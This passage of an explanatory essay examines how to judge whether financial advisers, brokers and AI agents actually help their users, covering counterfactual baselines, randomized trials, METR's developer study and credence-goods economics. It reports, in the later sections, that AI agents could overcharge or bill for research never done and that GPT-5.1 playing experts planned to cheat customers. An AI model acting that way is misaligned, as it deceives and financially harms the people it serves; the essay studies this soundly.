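Rossi and Utkus found a similar pattern in *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (2020), a study of customers of a Vanguard service that combines software with human advisers. The clients had previously managed their own money, and the service moved them from individual shares and actively managed funds into cheap index funds. Their risk-adjusted returns improved, mostly because they took less risk. The biggest gains went to people who had little investing experience, had kept a lot of cash or had traded often. Utkus worked for Vanguard, which had a commercial interest in a good result, although the finding that some clients gain much less than others does little to promote the service.

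A new client therefore can't learn much from an adviser's average result. Almost any sensible software will probably help a client who owns three stocks that a colleague recommended, but a client who already holds two index funds has little to fix and may pay the fee and gain nothing. The Indian customers who adopted the tool had better risk-adjusted returns than the rest even before they used it, so simply comparing users with non-users would have overstated its benefit.

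Some outsiders have tested automated advisers by becoming customers. Backend Benchmarking, an American research firm, opens accounts with real money at many of them and publishes the returns in *The Robo Report*. It compares each account with a blend of indexes in similar proportions, much as R.T. Jones did for its own customers. One outsider thus measures rival providers' results in the same way, which the Labor Department never required. The results also reflect fees and idle cash that a provider's model portfolio could omit.

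But the firm has its own business interests. It sells research on the industry and has close ties to Condor Capital, which manages money for clients and so competes with the companies in the rankings. An account opened for one imaginary investor also can't show how an adviser treats a different kind of client, such as a nervous investor with a pension. And a few years of returns are mostly luck.

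### Brokerage accounts for AI agents

Brokers that let AI agents trade in 2026 tell customers a lot about what the agent did. When Robinhood (2026) launched its service in May, it promised a notification for every trade, a live feed of the agent's activity and a running profit-and-loss figure. It did not mention a benchmark, so a customer could see a profit without knowing whether an index fund would have earned more.

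Robinhood makes one part of the measurement easier by having the agent trade from a separate account, so its results don't get mixed up with the customer's other investments. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists the information an agent could request from the broker at an early stage of the service, including the portfolio's value, what each holding cost and the order history. None of the listed tools compares the account with an index. The customer could ask the agent to make the comparison, but unless she names the index, the agent will choose the benchmark for its own performance.

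Some customers have invented their own benchmarks. A Robinhood executive told The Information that people were comparing the agent's performance with their own or comparing several agents with each other. Either comparison is more useful than a profit figure alone, but for the first few years it will mostly measure luck. Comparing the agent's results with the customer's own is also unfair if she gives the agent a little money to gamble with and keeps her serious savings in index funds.

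Public, another American broker, offers agents with less freedom. The customer describes a rule in plain language, checks how the software interprets it and switches it on. She can see which conditions the agent is monitoring, what it has done and every past transaction, according to FX News Group's *Public introduces AI Agents for portfolios*. She can use this record to check whether the agent followed her rule, but whether the rule makes money is largely a test of her own judgement.

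Public's *Agentic Brokerage Agreement* leaves all the checking to the customer. She must monitor how her agents perform, promptly review each completed transaction and act at once to limit losses. Public doesn't guarantee the accuracy of outputs such as "performance data", so she may be monitoring her agents with wrong figures. The agreement also forbids her to extract data from the service automatically, which could make it harder for her or a reviewer to build an independent comparison.

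Robinhood similarly states in *Put institutional power to work*, which advertises agents that customers can set up in its app, that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" third-party agents. Customers must make sure the agent works as intended. By default they approve each trade, which lets them stop an order that looks wrong but does not show them whether the agent's decisions are good overall. Webull and SoFi also leave responsibility with the customer, according to *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* from Finder, a comparison site that earns money from featured partners.

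The legal label on agentic trading accounts matters as much as the one on managed accounts in 401(k) plans. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* describes the account as self-directed and tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours", even when the agent trades without asking. On that view, the customer is her own manager, and nobody else has a record to publish. A managed account at least has a provider that chooses the investments and accepts some legal duty to the customer, and an employer that must monitor the provider.

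Foster and Sherman (2026) and several colleagues in the House of Representatives wrote to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American brokers and investment advisers, to ask whether a broker keeps its usual duties when a customer connects an outside agent. They also asked whether agents or their developers will have to act in the customer's best interest and keep records of their trades and recommendations. None of their 13 questions was about showing customers an agent's results beside a benchmark.

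## What the user would have done without the agent

A broker can show a customer every trade that her agent made, but nobody has a record of the trades she would have made herself. For one user and one task, the agent's effect is:

effect = outcome with the agent − outcome without the agent

Once the agent has acted, the user can't observe the outcome she would have got without it. Doing the job herself next year won't reveal it, because prices will have changed and she may have changed too. Unless there is a good clue, such as an insurer's renewal notice, anyone judging the agent has to estimate that outcome from other people or other occasions, which may differ in ways unrelated to the agent.

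Suppose people who use a certain shopping agent pay £600 on average for a laptop, and people who don't use it pay £650 for the same model. The provider advertises a saving of £50. But people who install a shopping agent may well be keen bargain hunters, and on their own these users would have paid £610:

650 − 600 = (650 − 610) + (610 − 600) = 40 + 10

Suppose an agent's users pay £600, non-users pay £650, and the users would have paid £610 without the agent. The agent saves its users £10. The other £40 is a selection effect, a difference between users and non-users that existed before the agent did anything. Anyone can collect the £600 and £650 figures from receipts, but researchers have to estimate the £610.

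Selection can also make an agent look worse than it is. Suppose its users are poor shoppers who would have paid £680 alone and pay £660 with the agent. It saves them £20 each, but they still pay £10 more than everyone else. Something similar may have happened with human advisers to university employees in Oregon. Employees who followed the advice of commission-earning advisers had an average return of 1.81 percent a year, compared with 3.35 percent for those who managed their own investments, according to Lundquist College of Business' *Investment Intelligence*. The advice may have been poor, but the employees who wanted it may also have been those who would have done worst alone.

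### Oregon employees who lost access to brokers

In *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?*, a later study of the same retirement plan, Chalmers and Reuter (2020) tried to separate the two explanations. Until November 2007, employees could choose a provider whose brokers gave face-to-face recommendations, or one that left them to pick from a menu. The university system then replaced the first provider, for new employees, with one that put people in a target-date fund unless they chose something else. Chalmers and Reuter used this change to estimate how people who wanted a broker would have invested without one.

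Chalmers and Reuter first worked out which employees tended to want a broker. Demand was higher among employees who were younger, earned less or had less education, and much lower among staff of economics departments and business schools. Of the quarter of employees with the highest predicted demand, 39.2 percent had chosen the provider with brokers, compared with 14.8 percent of the quarter with the lowest. Chalmers and Reuter then looked for similar people among the new employees, who could not choose a broker. Of the new employees in the quarter with the highest predicted demand, 47.5 percent chose a target-date fund, compared with 28.7 percent in the lowest quarter.

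A target-date fund was therefore a reasonable guess at what many broker clients would have held if one had been available. The clients earned significantly less after fees than Fidelity's target-date funds for people their age, both in total and after adjusting for risk. Chalmers and Reuter conclude that few if any of the people likely to want a broker would have been worse off if the university system had made the switch earlier.

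Before the switch, the default was a money market fund, which is about as safe as a deposit and earns about as little. Among people the model predicted would want a broker, those who used one took more market risk than those who didn't. The difference in beta is 0.20 in Chalmers and Reuter's summary, while a later review, *Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice* (Reuter and Schoar, 2024), gives about 0.5. If shares return 5 percentage points a year more than a deposit, the smaller difference adds about 1 point a year before the broker's fees and the larger adds about 2.5. The same broker could therefore help someone who would otherwise have held the money market fund but be a waste of money for someone who would otherwise have held a target-date fund.

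The prediction is rough, since most people in the top quarter hadn't chosen a broker even when they could. The data also end in December 2009, so the new employees had at most 26 months of returns, and their choices are better evidence than their returns. The method would still suit AI agents. If a provider launches an agent in one country a year before launching it in another, researchers can compare similar shoppers in both.

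### What a gap from a model portfolio can mean

Studies of financial advice more often compare clients' holdings with a model portfolio than with what the clients would have held without advice, and they treat any shortfall as a sign of conflicts of interest. Reuter and Schoar object that a shortfall can have many causes. The client may have asked for those investments, the adviser may have compromised between the client's wishes and his own recommendation, or he may believe in bad investments himself. They cite a Canadian study in which advisers held the same expensive funds as their clients, traded as heavily and did just as badly, and this continued after they left the industry.

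A user might tell her trading agent never to buy shares in oil companies. If oil shares then soar and her account finishes 2 points behind the market, her instruction may account for the entire gap. A fairer benchmark would be a cheap fund that also excludes oil.

Clients' wishes don't fully explain their portfolios, however. Reuter and Schoar also describe a study of about 800,000 Canadian clients and more than 10,000 advisers. The share of a client's money in risky investments depended far more on who her adviser was than on her risk tolerance, income, wealth and other recorded traits. Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th raised that share by 20 percentage points. The results were much the same among clients who had changed advisers for reasons probably unrelated to their preferences. A provider that blames its customers' wishes for poor results should be able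 to show that customers with different wishes get different portfolios.

Reuter and Schoar think the right benchmark for whether advice harms a client is what the client would have done without it, though researchers may have no good way of finding that out.

### Selling the same house with and without a broker

Home sales offer another way to estimate what would have happened without the agent, because the same house may sell once through a broker and once without one. Bernheim and Meer (2008), in *Do Real Estate Brokers Add Value When Listing Services Are Unbundled?*, studied about 800 homes on land owned by Stanford University. Only faculty and some senior staff can buy these homes, and the university's housing office lists them for free, so a seller without a broker reaches the same buyers as one with a broker. The data cover 755 sales between 1980 and early 2008, and 133 of the sellers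 used brokers.

Homes sold through brokers had higher prices, but they were also larger and better. When Bernheim and Meer controlled for size, number of rooms, age and other recorded features, the difference almost disappeared. They then gave each home its own baseline price, which accounts for anything about the home that stays the same, including things no database records, such as its view. With that adjustment, using a broker lowered the price by 5.9 to 7.7 percent, or about $47,000 to $62,000 on a home that would otherwise sell for $800,000. The seller also pays a commission of 5 or 6 percent.

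This method can't control for things that change between sales. For example, a professor who has to leave by August might both hire a broker and accept a low offer. Bernheim and Meer found no evidence that the sellers who used brokers were simply weaker negotiators, which they could check because some people sold more than one home. They found some evidence that brokers sold homes faster, but the combined cost of using one was nearly $100,000 for the average home, and they doubt that many sellers would knowingly give up that much for speed or convenience. After homeowners saw an early version of the paper in late 2006, the share of sellers using brokers fell from 59.5 to 28.6 percent within a year, which suggests that many hadn't known how much a broker was costing them.

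Hendel, Nevo and Ortalo-Magné reached a different result with data from an ordinary housing market. They compared homes sold through full-service brokers with homes that owners advertised on a website, adjusted for differences in the homes and sellers, and found that brokers had no effect on price. But those brokers also gave sellers access to a shared database of homes for sale, which the other sellers lacked. As Bernheim and Meer point out, the database could have raised prices while the rest of the brokers' work lowered them. Both studies could be right, because "without a broker" means something different in each. The same problem would arise if an AI agent came with a membership that gave users 10 percent off, because they could save money even if the agent chose badly.

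### Offers of legal help by random draw

If help is assigned at random, the people who get it and the people who don't should on average have done equally well on their own. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) describes an experiment of this kind at the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, an office run by law students. The Bureau had more requests than it could handle from people in disputes over unemployment benefits. Between 2008 and 2010, the researchers randomly chose 78 of 207 people to receive an offer of representation. The other 129 got a list of organisations that might help.

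Of those with an offer, 76 percent won their cases, compared with 72 percent of the rest (adjusted for the odds of an offer, which varied with the time of year). That difference could easily be chance. With some statistical modelling, the plausible range runs from 6 percentage points worse to 9 points better. The effect on speed was clearer. Cases with an offer took 53.1 days on average, compared with 37.3 for the others. Delay harms people who were wrongly refused benefits and have no pay coming in.

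Earlier studies compared people with and without representatives and found that representation helped a lot. Greiner and Pattanayak don't trust those studies, because determined people may be more likely to look for a lawyer and lawyers may pick stronger cases. They also warn against concluding that the students did poor work. In these hearings an official collects the documents and asks most of the questions, so people may manage quite well alone.

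The offer's effect isn't the same as the effect of having a representative, because the researchers couldn't force anyone to accept help or stop the others from finding it. About 39 percent of the people without an offer probably did find help elsewhere. A common way to adjust for this is:

effect of using help = effect of the offer ÷ (share using help with an offer − share using it without)

The measured difference before rounding was 4.7 points. If 90 percent of those with an offer used a representative, the estimate would be 4.7 ÷ (0.90 − 0.39), or about 9 points, and the plausible range would widen to roughly −12 to +18. The adjustment also assumes that help from elsewhere was as good as Harvard's and that an offer changes nothing unless the person takes it up. Greiner and Pattanayak drew no firm conclusion about the effect of representation itself on winning.

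The provider of an AI agent could run such a test cheaply if it had a waiting list. It would invite people at random and later compare everyone invited early, including those who never used their invitation, with everyone who wasn't. Some people on the waiting list would turn to a rival agent, and the more who did, the less the provider would learn about how people choose without any agent.

### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

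People can also be their own comparison group if they do many tasks. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran such an experiment with 16 experienced software developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had them list 246 pieces of real work on projects they knew well. A random draw then decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. No one did the same task twice, but each developer worked under both conditions, so a fast or slow worker couldn't distort the comparison much. The measure was:

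change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, so a job that would have taken 100 minutes took 119. They had forecast 76 minutes, and after the study they still believed it had taken about 80. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted just over 60.

The slowdown is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 2 to 39 percent. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, puts the probability of a true slowdown at only 66 to 79 percent if such trials vary as much as those in medicine and economics. The tools are also old by now, since most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The evidence that developers misjudged the effect is stronger, because even if AI had slowed them by only 2 percent, a belief that it had saved them 20 percent of their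 time would be wrong by 22 points.

This casts doubt on the easiest way to estimate the unassisted outcome, which is to ask the user. The participants were experts who had done similar work for years and had just done part of it without AI. A shopper who has used an agent for a year has less experience on which to base an estimate.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the returning developers and 4 percent less for the new ones, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI than in the first study, but it considers the new data too unreliable to show by how much.

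METR's main trouble was finding developers willing to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruiting harder.

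The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour unaided. AI saves 5 percent of the time on six of them and 60 percent on the other four. The average saving is (6 × 5 + 4 × 60) ÷ 10 = 27 percent. If she leaves those four out of the experiment, the measured saving is only 5 percent. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to account for the missing tasks and developers and arrived at a speedup of about 20 percent, but it deliberately used assumptions that favour AI.

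### How to count the time saved

METR had another problem that will be familiar to users of shopping agents. Some developers started an agent on one task and did something unrelated while it ran, so they found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. If the agent runs for an hour and the developer spends ten minutes instructing it and ten checking its work, she waits 80 minutes for the result but gives it only 20 minutes of attention. The 80 minutes matter if she needs the result urgently. For most users the 20 minutes are the cost:

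time saved = time the task would have taken her alone − time spent instructing, checking and correcting the agent

Multiplying the hours an agent saves a user by what an hour is worth to her gives an amount that can be added to the money saved. Both savings have to be measured against the same choice she would have made without the agent. Suppose an agent finds a mobile phone plan for £240 a year and charges £10. The user spends 15 minutes on this and values her time at £20 an hour. Without the agent, she might have kept her old plan, which costs £300, or spent two hours searching and found one for £230.

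| What she would have done | Money gained after the fee | Value of time saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the old plan | £50 | −£5 | £45 |
| Searched for two hours | −£20 | £35 | £15 |

A provider could overstate the gain by claiming that the agent saved a user £85, made up of £50 in money and £35 worth of time. She saved the £50 only if she would never have searched without the agent, and she saved the time only if she would have. If she thinks she was equally likely to have searched or not, her best estimate of the gain is £30.

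The value of the time an agent saves also depends on how the user would have spent it and what she does instead. Saving her an hour of work may be worth her wage, but saving her an hour in shoe shops may be worth nothing if she would have enjoyed it. If she uses the free hour to supervise another agent, that hour should be subtracted from the time the second agent saves.

### When hardly anyone chooses unaided

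One of METR's developers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If shoppers come to feel the same way, the people who still shop without an agent will be unusual, perhaps enthusiasts with plenty of time or people who distrust software. Their choices would give researchers little evidence of what agent users would have done on their own.

Users may also get worse at choosing without the agent. Suppose the laptop buyers who would have paid £610 stop following prices because the agent does it for them. A few years later they would pay £640 on their own, while the agent still gets them the laptop for £600. Its measured effect has risen from £10 to £40, though the agent hasn't improved. The £40 figure is right for a user deciding whether to cancel now, but £10 is closer for one asking whether it was wise to start using the agent.

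Sellers could also change what users would have paid without an agent. If most customers have agents that look for discounts, a shop might raise its list prices and give discounts only to those who ask. People without agents would then pay more, and each agent would look more valuable, although shoppers as a group might be no better off than before agents existed. Comparing users with non-users at one moment would miss this. Detecting it would require comparing current prices with those from before agents arrived, or from places where few people use them, and adjusting for everything else that had changed.

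METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone is assigned the same tasks. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none. That would stop developers from choosing which tasks to hold back, but even more of them would probably refuse to take part.

A simpler method is for the user to write down, on perhaps one purchase in ten, what she would buy and at what price before she looks at the agent's suggestion. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, subjects and agents also chose separately from the same pairs. Writing down her choices takes some of the time she wanted to save, and a weekly shopper would collect only about five comparisons a year. A provider could combine such records from thousands of users, as long as it picked the purchases at random. Eventually, though, it may be more useful to compare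 the agent with another agent, since that is what most users would switch to.

### Which of her choices should count

Everyone agrees that a lower price for the laptop is better, but an agent is harder to judge when it changes what the user buys. Some Oregon employees without a broker kept their savings in the money market fund, and a broker would probably have moved the money into shares. That would have exposed them to unwanted risk if they were in the fund because they wanted to be, but it would probably have helped them if they were only anxious or hadn't got round to choosing. Reuter and Schoar describe a theory of the second case, in which a trusted adviser gives nervous clients the peace of mind to own shares. The clients are better off as long as his fee is smaller than the gain.

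What the user would have chosen without the agent is the baseline for measuring the agent's effect, and for that purpose it should include her mistakes. People also use it as evidence of what is good for her, but then her mistakes are a problem, because an agent that copies her choices perfectly will copy the bad ones too.

The obvious fix is to ask what the user would have chosen if she had understood the facts. Suppose she picks a £90 hotel over a £100 one because she hasn't seen that the £90 hotel adds a £30 fee at the desk. An agent that books the £100 hotel has departed from her choice and served her well. But a provider could defend almost any departure this way. The defence is strong for the fee, which anyone can check. It is much weaker if the agent books a hotel with a gym because people who exercise live longer.

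Asking her afterwards helps because she has now slept in the hotel. But her answer will also reflect luck, such as a noisy wedding downstairs, and she still doesn't know what the other hotel was like. The participants in Project Deal rated worse deals about as highly as better ones, and the developers in METR's study were wrong about their own working time. Her verdict is much better evidence of whether she liked the room than of whether the agent found a good price.

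In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a stricter way to use people's choices. People choose differently depending on how someone presents the options, so Bernheim and Rangel count one option as better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the presentation. An analyst may ignore choices she made while misunderstanding the options, such as the choice involving the hidden fee.

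Say a traveller picks a £90 hotel over a £120 one when a website sorts by price, but picks the £120 one when it sorts by guest rating. She never picks a £150 hotel when the £120 one is available. The £120 hotel is therefore better for her than the £150 one, and an agent makes a mistake if it books the £150 one when the £120 one is available. But the approach can't rank the £90 hotel against the £120 one. Similarly, if she would pay £5 extra for breakfast under one presentation and £12 under another, the approach values breakfast at between £5 and £12 for her.

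A main criticism is that the approach helps least with confused buyers, who have the most to gain from a good agent, because it can rank fewer options the more a person's choices depend on presentation. An analyst can rank more options by discarding more of the buyer's choices as mistakes, but that requires a theory of what a mistake is, which the choices alone can't supply. With hotels, the analyst would have to decide whether sorting by price helped the traveller see what she cared about or distracted her from it.

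## Hired experts whose quality stays hidden

A driver whose car won't start doesn't know whether it needs oil or a new engine, whereas a traveller choosing a hotel at least knows she needs a bed. The mechanic who tells the driver what's wrong usually also sells the repair. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways he can take advantage of this. He undertreats her if he adds oil when the car needs an engine. He overtreats her if he replaces the engine when oil would have been enough. He overcharges her if the car needs only oil and he adds it but bills her for an engine.

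| | Car needs oil | Car needs an engine |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic adds oil | Car works | Car doesn't work |
| Mechanic replaces the engine | Car works | Car works |

The driver is satisfied in three of these four cases, and she may not know which repair she got. She learns that the repair was too small only if the car still doesn't run.

An AI agent that bills by the token could fail its user in the same ways. It might spend an hour researching a question that one search would have answered, or its provider might bill for research that never happened. Undertreatment may be even harder to spot than in a garage, because a purchase can look fine even if the agent barely searched.

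### When sellers have no reason to cheat

Economists often study these markets with a simple game. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) uses its standard numbers. A customer gains 10 if an expert solves her problem and nothing if he doesn't, and she pays him either way. Half of customers have a small problem and half have a big one. The cheap treatment costs the expert 2 and solves only small problems, while the expensive one costs him 6 and solves both kinds. A customer who doesn't hire an expert gets 1.6.

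With no rules, a selfish expert gives everyone the cheap treatment and charges the higher of his two prices. Customers expect this. They have an even chance of gaining 10, so their expected payoff is 5 minus the price, and they will pay no more than 3 (prices are whole numbers). Trade still takes place, but half of the customers are left with their problem unsolved.

Customers do better if they can verify which treatment they got, for example by asking the mechanic to put the old part in the boot. The mechanic then has to charge the price of the treatment he gave, so his choice depends on which treatment has the larger margin.

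| Price of cheap treatment | Price of expensive treatment | Expert's margins | What he gives | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 0 and 1 | Always the expensive one | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 and 0 | Always the cheap one | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 and 1 | What she needs | 5 |

The expert earns 1 per customer in every row. The customer gains most when the expert's margins are equal across treatments, because unequal margins would let the expert gain from providing the wrong one. Customers who understand this go to experts with equal margins, and competition forces the other experts to equalize theirs.

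Liability also works, because an expert can't undertreat if the law or a warranty obliges him to solve the problem. He will still bill everyone at the high price, but customers expect that and compare only the high prices, which competition pushes down to 5. His treatments cost him 4 on average, so he earns 1 on average and the customer again gains 5.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that a market with verifiable treatment or liability serves customers efficiently if two other conditions hold. Customers must all have the same chance of a big problem and the same gain from a solution, and each must stay with the expert who diagnoses her. If customers differ, an expert with little competition may serve some honestly and give others the same treatment whatever they need. If customers can easily walk away, some will pay for several diagnoses of one problem. Repeated diagnoses would waste less money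 with AI agents, since asking another one costs very little.

The proof also assumes that an expert with nothing to gain from cheating will be honest, and that customers know what each treatment costs the expert. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call the second assumption very strong. Still, the theory gives a user who can't judge her agent's work something she may be able to check, which is how its provider earns money. According to Dulleck and Kerschbamer, insurance brokers and travel agents earn similar margins whatever the customer buys. A shopping agent resembles them if it has a flat fee, but not if its provider collects commission from only some shops. A provider that charges by the token may earn more from long research than from short.

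### How estate agents sell their own homes

The way experts act for themselves can reveal what they hide from clients. An estate agent knows better than his client what the client's house could fetch, but he keeps only a small part of any increase. If his share is 1.5 percent, holding out for another $10,000 earns him $150 and may take two weekends of viewings. When he sells his own house, he keeps nearly all of the $10,000.

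Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared homes that real estate agents sold for themselves with homes they sold for clients. After adjusting for the homes' recorded features, they found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7 percent more, or $11,100 on a $300,000 house, and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. Both differences fit the theory that agents persuade clients to sell too cheaply and too quickly.

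But agents may simply own nicer homes. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, studied sales in Phoenix and Atlanta and at first found a similar premium of 3 to 4 percent. The premium disappeared when they accounted for the wording of each listing, which can reveal features that a database leaves out. They concluded that earlier studies had missed differences between the homes and wrongly attributed the premium to the agents' inside knowledge. The published version, *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?* (Liu, Nowak and colleagues, 2020), reaches the same conclusion.

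This is a serious problem for the 3.7 percent figure, although it may not explain the whole difference. Agents usually write the listings, so if they take more care over the text for their own homes, adjusting for the text also removes some of the extra effort that Levitt and Syverson wanted to measure. The longer time on the market is ambiguous too, because an agent may be in less of a hurry than a client who is starting a job in another city. Bernheim and Meer's comparison of the same Stanford homes sold with and without brokers doesn't depend on who owns the nicer houses, so it is better evidence that brokers can cost sellers money.

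Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study which found that the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Surgeons may operate too readily on patients who can't judge whether they need surgery, but doctors and their families may also be healthier.

### The same repair job in dozens of shops

A researcher who already knows what is wrong with a computer can check whether a repair shop charges for the right work. In *Insurance coverage of customers induces dishonesty of sellers*, Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2016) sent undercover customers to have computers repaired and told some of the shops that insurance would cover the bill. The average bill was about €70 without insurance and more than 80 percent higher with it, mostly because shops charged for unnecessary parts and exaggerated their working time. Repair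 shops that the researchers surveyed attributed the higher bills mainly to insured customers caring less about the cost.

According to TechSpot, the researchers visited 61 shops and excluded three that said the computer was beyond repair or not worth repairing. Four shops billed for parts they hadn't installed; two of them had heard about the insurance and two hadn't. Another five charged for unnecessary repairs, and all five had heard about the insurance. If insurance made no difference and the two groups were the same size, all five would be in the insured group only about 3 percent of the time.

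These numbers are small, and the experiment is better evidence of how insurance affects repair bills than of how honest repair shops usually are. Leaving out the three shops may also understate dishonesty, since a technician who says a repairable computer can't be fixed may want to sell a new one.

The shops seem to have charged more when they thought the customer wouldn't mind. A seller who knows that an AI agent is paying for someone who rarely reads her statements may be tempted to charge more too.

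### Identical share orders at several brokers

Researchers can see whether two brokers get different prices for the same order, even though nobody knows the right price of a share to the cent. Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025), in *The “Actual Retail Price” of Equity Trades*, used six accounts at five American brokers to place 85,000 market orders (orders to trade at once at the best available price). They chose 128 stocks and sent the brokers orders of the same type and size at the same time, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *Study Details Payment for Order Flow Impact on Equity Purchase Prices* (2022).

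Buying a share and then selling it cost an average of 0.07 percent in the cheapest account and 0.46 percent in the most expensive, before any commission. On an average retail trade of $8,000, that is $5.60 compared with $36.80. WashU Olin's *Study finds ‘astonishing’ differences in brokers’ pricing of stock trades* (2022), an article from one researcher's university, reports that each hundredth of a percentage point costs retail traders $2.8 billion a year. The size of the range surprised the researchers, who had already known that commission-free trading wasn't really free.

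Schwarz and colleagues found that wholesalers, the trading firms that pay brokers for sending them orders, systematically gave different brokers different prices for the same trade. Differences in these payments, known as payment for order flow, didn't explain the differences in price.

A customer with the most expensive account could not have discovered this from her own statement, which would have shown only a plausible price. The orders that revealed it were all of one type, placed at five brokers, and the ranking may have changed since. Comparing them could show which account was cheapest, but not whether even that account was getting a good price.

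### What these methods would need for AI agents

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness | Cost with AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the expert's own deals with clients' | Cases where the expert acts for himself | His own cases may be different | Low, but the results are hard to interpret |
| Bring a prepared problem | A known right answer | Many tasks don't have one | Lower for tasks done online |
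| Place identical orders at once | Several sellers and one request | All of them may do badly | Very low |

Identical requests are much easier to make of AI agents than of human experts. A user can give several agents the same task, as Dentsu did on Black Friday, and stop them all before they pay.

Prepared problems also take less work to use with AI agents, because nobody has to carry a computer into 61 shops. A tester could invent a household, work out which insurance policy suits it best, and give the case to an agent a hundred times. Most of the work would be in finding the right answer.

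An AI agent owns no house, so it is less clear what acting for itself would mean. A tester could tell the agent that the money belongs to its provider and see whether it searches for longer, but this might only measure how the agent responds to a sentence in its instructions. A better test would vary the commission that the provider earns on a product and check whether the agent recommends that product more often. This would be easy for the provider to run but difficult for most outsiders.

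### AI experts selling to AI customers

An AI agent might also help by taking the confused customer's place. Erlei and Meub point out that language models have access to extensive expert knowledge and can reason about a seller's incentives, which most drivers don't do. To test whether this helps, they had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play the game described above, with four AI experts competing for four AI customers.

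Erlei and Meub ran some markets with no rules, some with verifiable treatment and some with liability. They either gave the experts no stated goal or told them to maximise their own earnings, to care only about fairness, or to maximise the combined earnings of expert and customer. Each combination ran 50 times as a single round. The markets without liability also ran 15 times over 16 rounds, either with anonymous experts or with experts whom customers could recognise from earlier rounds.

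In single rounds without rules, the experts with no stated goal behaved like the selfish ones, always planning to give the cheap treatment and charge the high price. Customers avoided all experts except those maximising combined earnings, who charged so little that they lost money. When experts were liable, every customer took part.

With verifiable treatment, the AI customers didn't work out the experts' incentives. Experts with no stated goal charged about 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, so their margins were 2 and 1. A customer should have expected the cheap treatment every time and an average gain of 5 − 4 = 1, which is less than the 1.6 for staying away. Every customer went to them anyway. Selfish experts charged about 5 and 9. Those margins are equal, which in theory is a sign of honesty, but no customer came. (This was lucky, because the selfish experts also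 planned to cheat.)

Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most customers took part, but experts without a fair or generous goal kept cheating. Erlei and Meub compared the results with those of human players in an earlier experiment, Dulleck et al. (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. These are the customers' average earnings per round:

| Players | No rules, anonymous experts | No rules, recognisable experts | Verifiable, anonymous experts | Verifiable, recognisable experts |
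|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.21 | 0.94 | 2.18 | 2.59 |
| AI, no stated goal | 1.61 | 2.87 | 1.33 | 2.91 |
| AI, selfish experts | 2.50 | 0.87 | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| AI, fair experts | 5.55 | 4.42 | 4.04 | 4.10 |
| AI, combined earnings | 6.23 | 6.42 | 5.56 | 4.94 |

AI customers clearly did better than people when the experts had a fair or generous goal. It is doubtful that they did better otherwise, because some of the figures don't fit the rest of the results. For example, customers of selfish, anonymous experts reportedly earned an average of 2.50. Those experts left every big problem unsolved and charged 3.95 on average, so with an even mix of problems, a customer should have earned about 5 − 3.95 = 1.05 per visit. Two-thirds of customers visited an expert and the others got 1.6, which gives an overall average of about 1.2, almost the same as for people. The most likely explanation is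 that those markets happened to have many more small problems than big ones.

The customers' large gains also came partly at the experts' expense. Without rules, experts who maximised combined earnings lost about 1 per round, a loss no business could keep absorbing. Fair experts with verifiable treatment look more sustainable, since they earned about 1 per round and their customers earned about 4.

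AI customers also tended to choose the same expert. When there were no rules and experts were anonymous and had no stated goal, each expert who had any customers served about 3 of the 4 on average, compared with 1.5 in the human experiment. If nearly everyone uses one expert, customers have few results from other experts to compare with their own.

These results come from one model playing both sides under instructions to pretend to be a participant, and newer models may behave differently. People played the game in an earlier experiment by Erlei, *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025). Human experts who cared about their customers won business from selfish experts by handing their decisions to an AI model with a goal that customers could read. When customers couldn't see the goal, they trusted AI experts less than human ones.

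A published goal can therefore partly replace liability, provided that the agent follows it. But the goal's wording matters, because an agent that maximises the combined earnings of user and provider has no reason to avoid overcharging, which moves money from one to the other without changing the total.

### What reputation can punish

Most people leave a bad mechanic for another one, and the threat of losing a regular customer can keep a seller honest. In the game, an honest expert who charges 3 and 7 earns 1 per visit. If he can hide which treatment he gave, he can give a customer with a big problem the cheap one, charge her 7 and earn 5, which is 4 more than he would earn honestly. But her problem remains, so she won't come back. If she would otherwise have returned more than four times, he loses more than he gained. A garage that expects to service a customer's car twice a year for a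 decade has a good reason to do the job properly.

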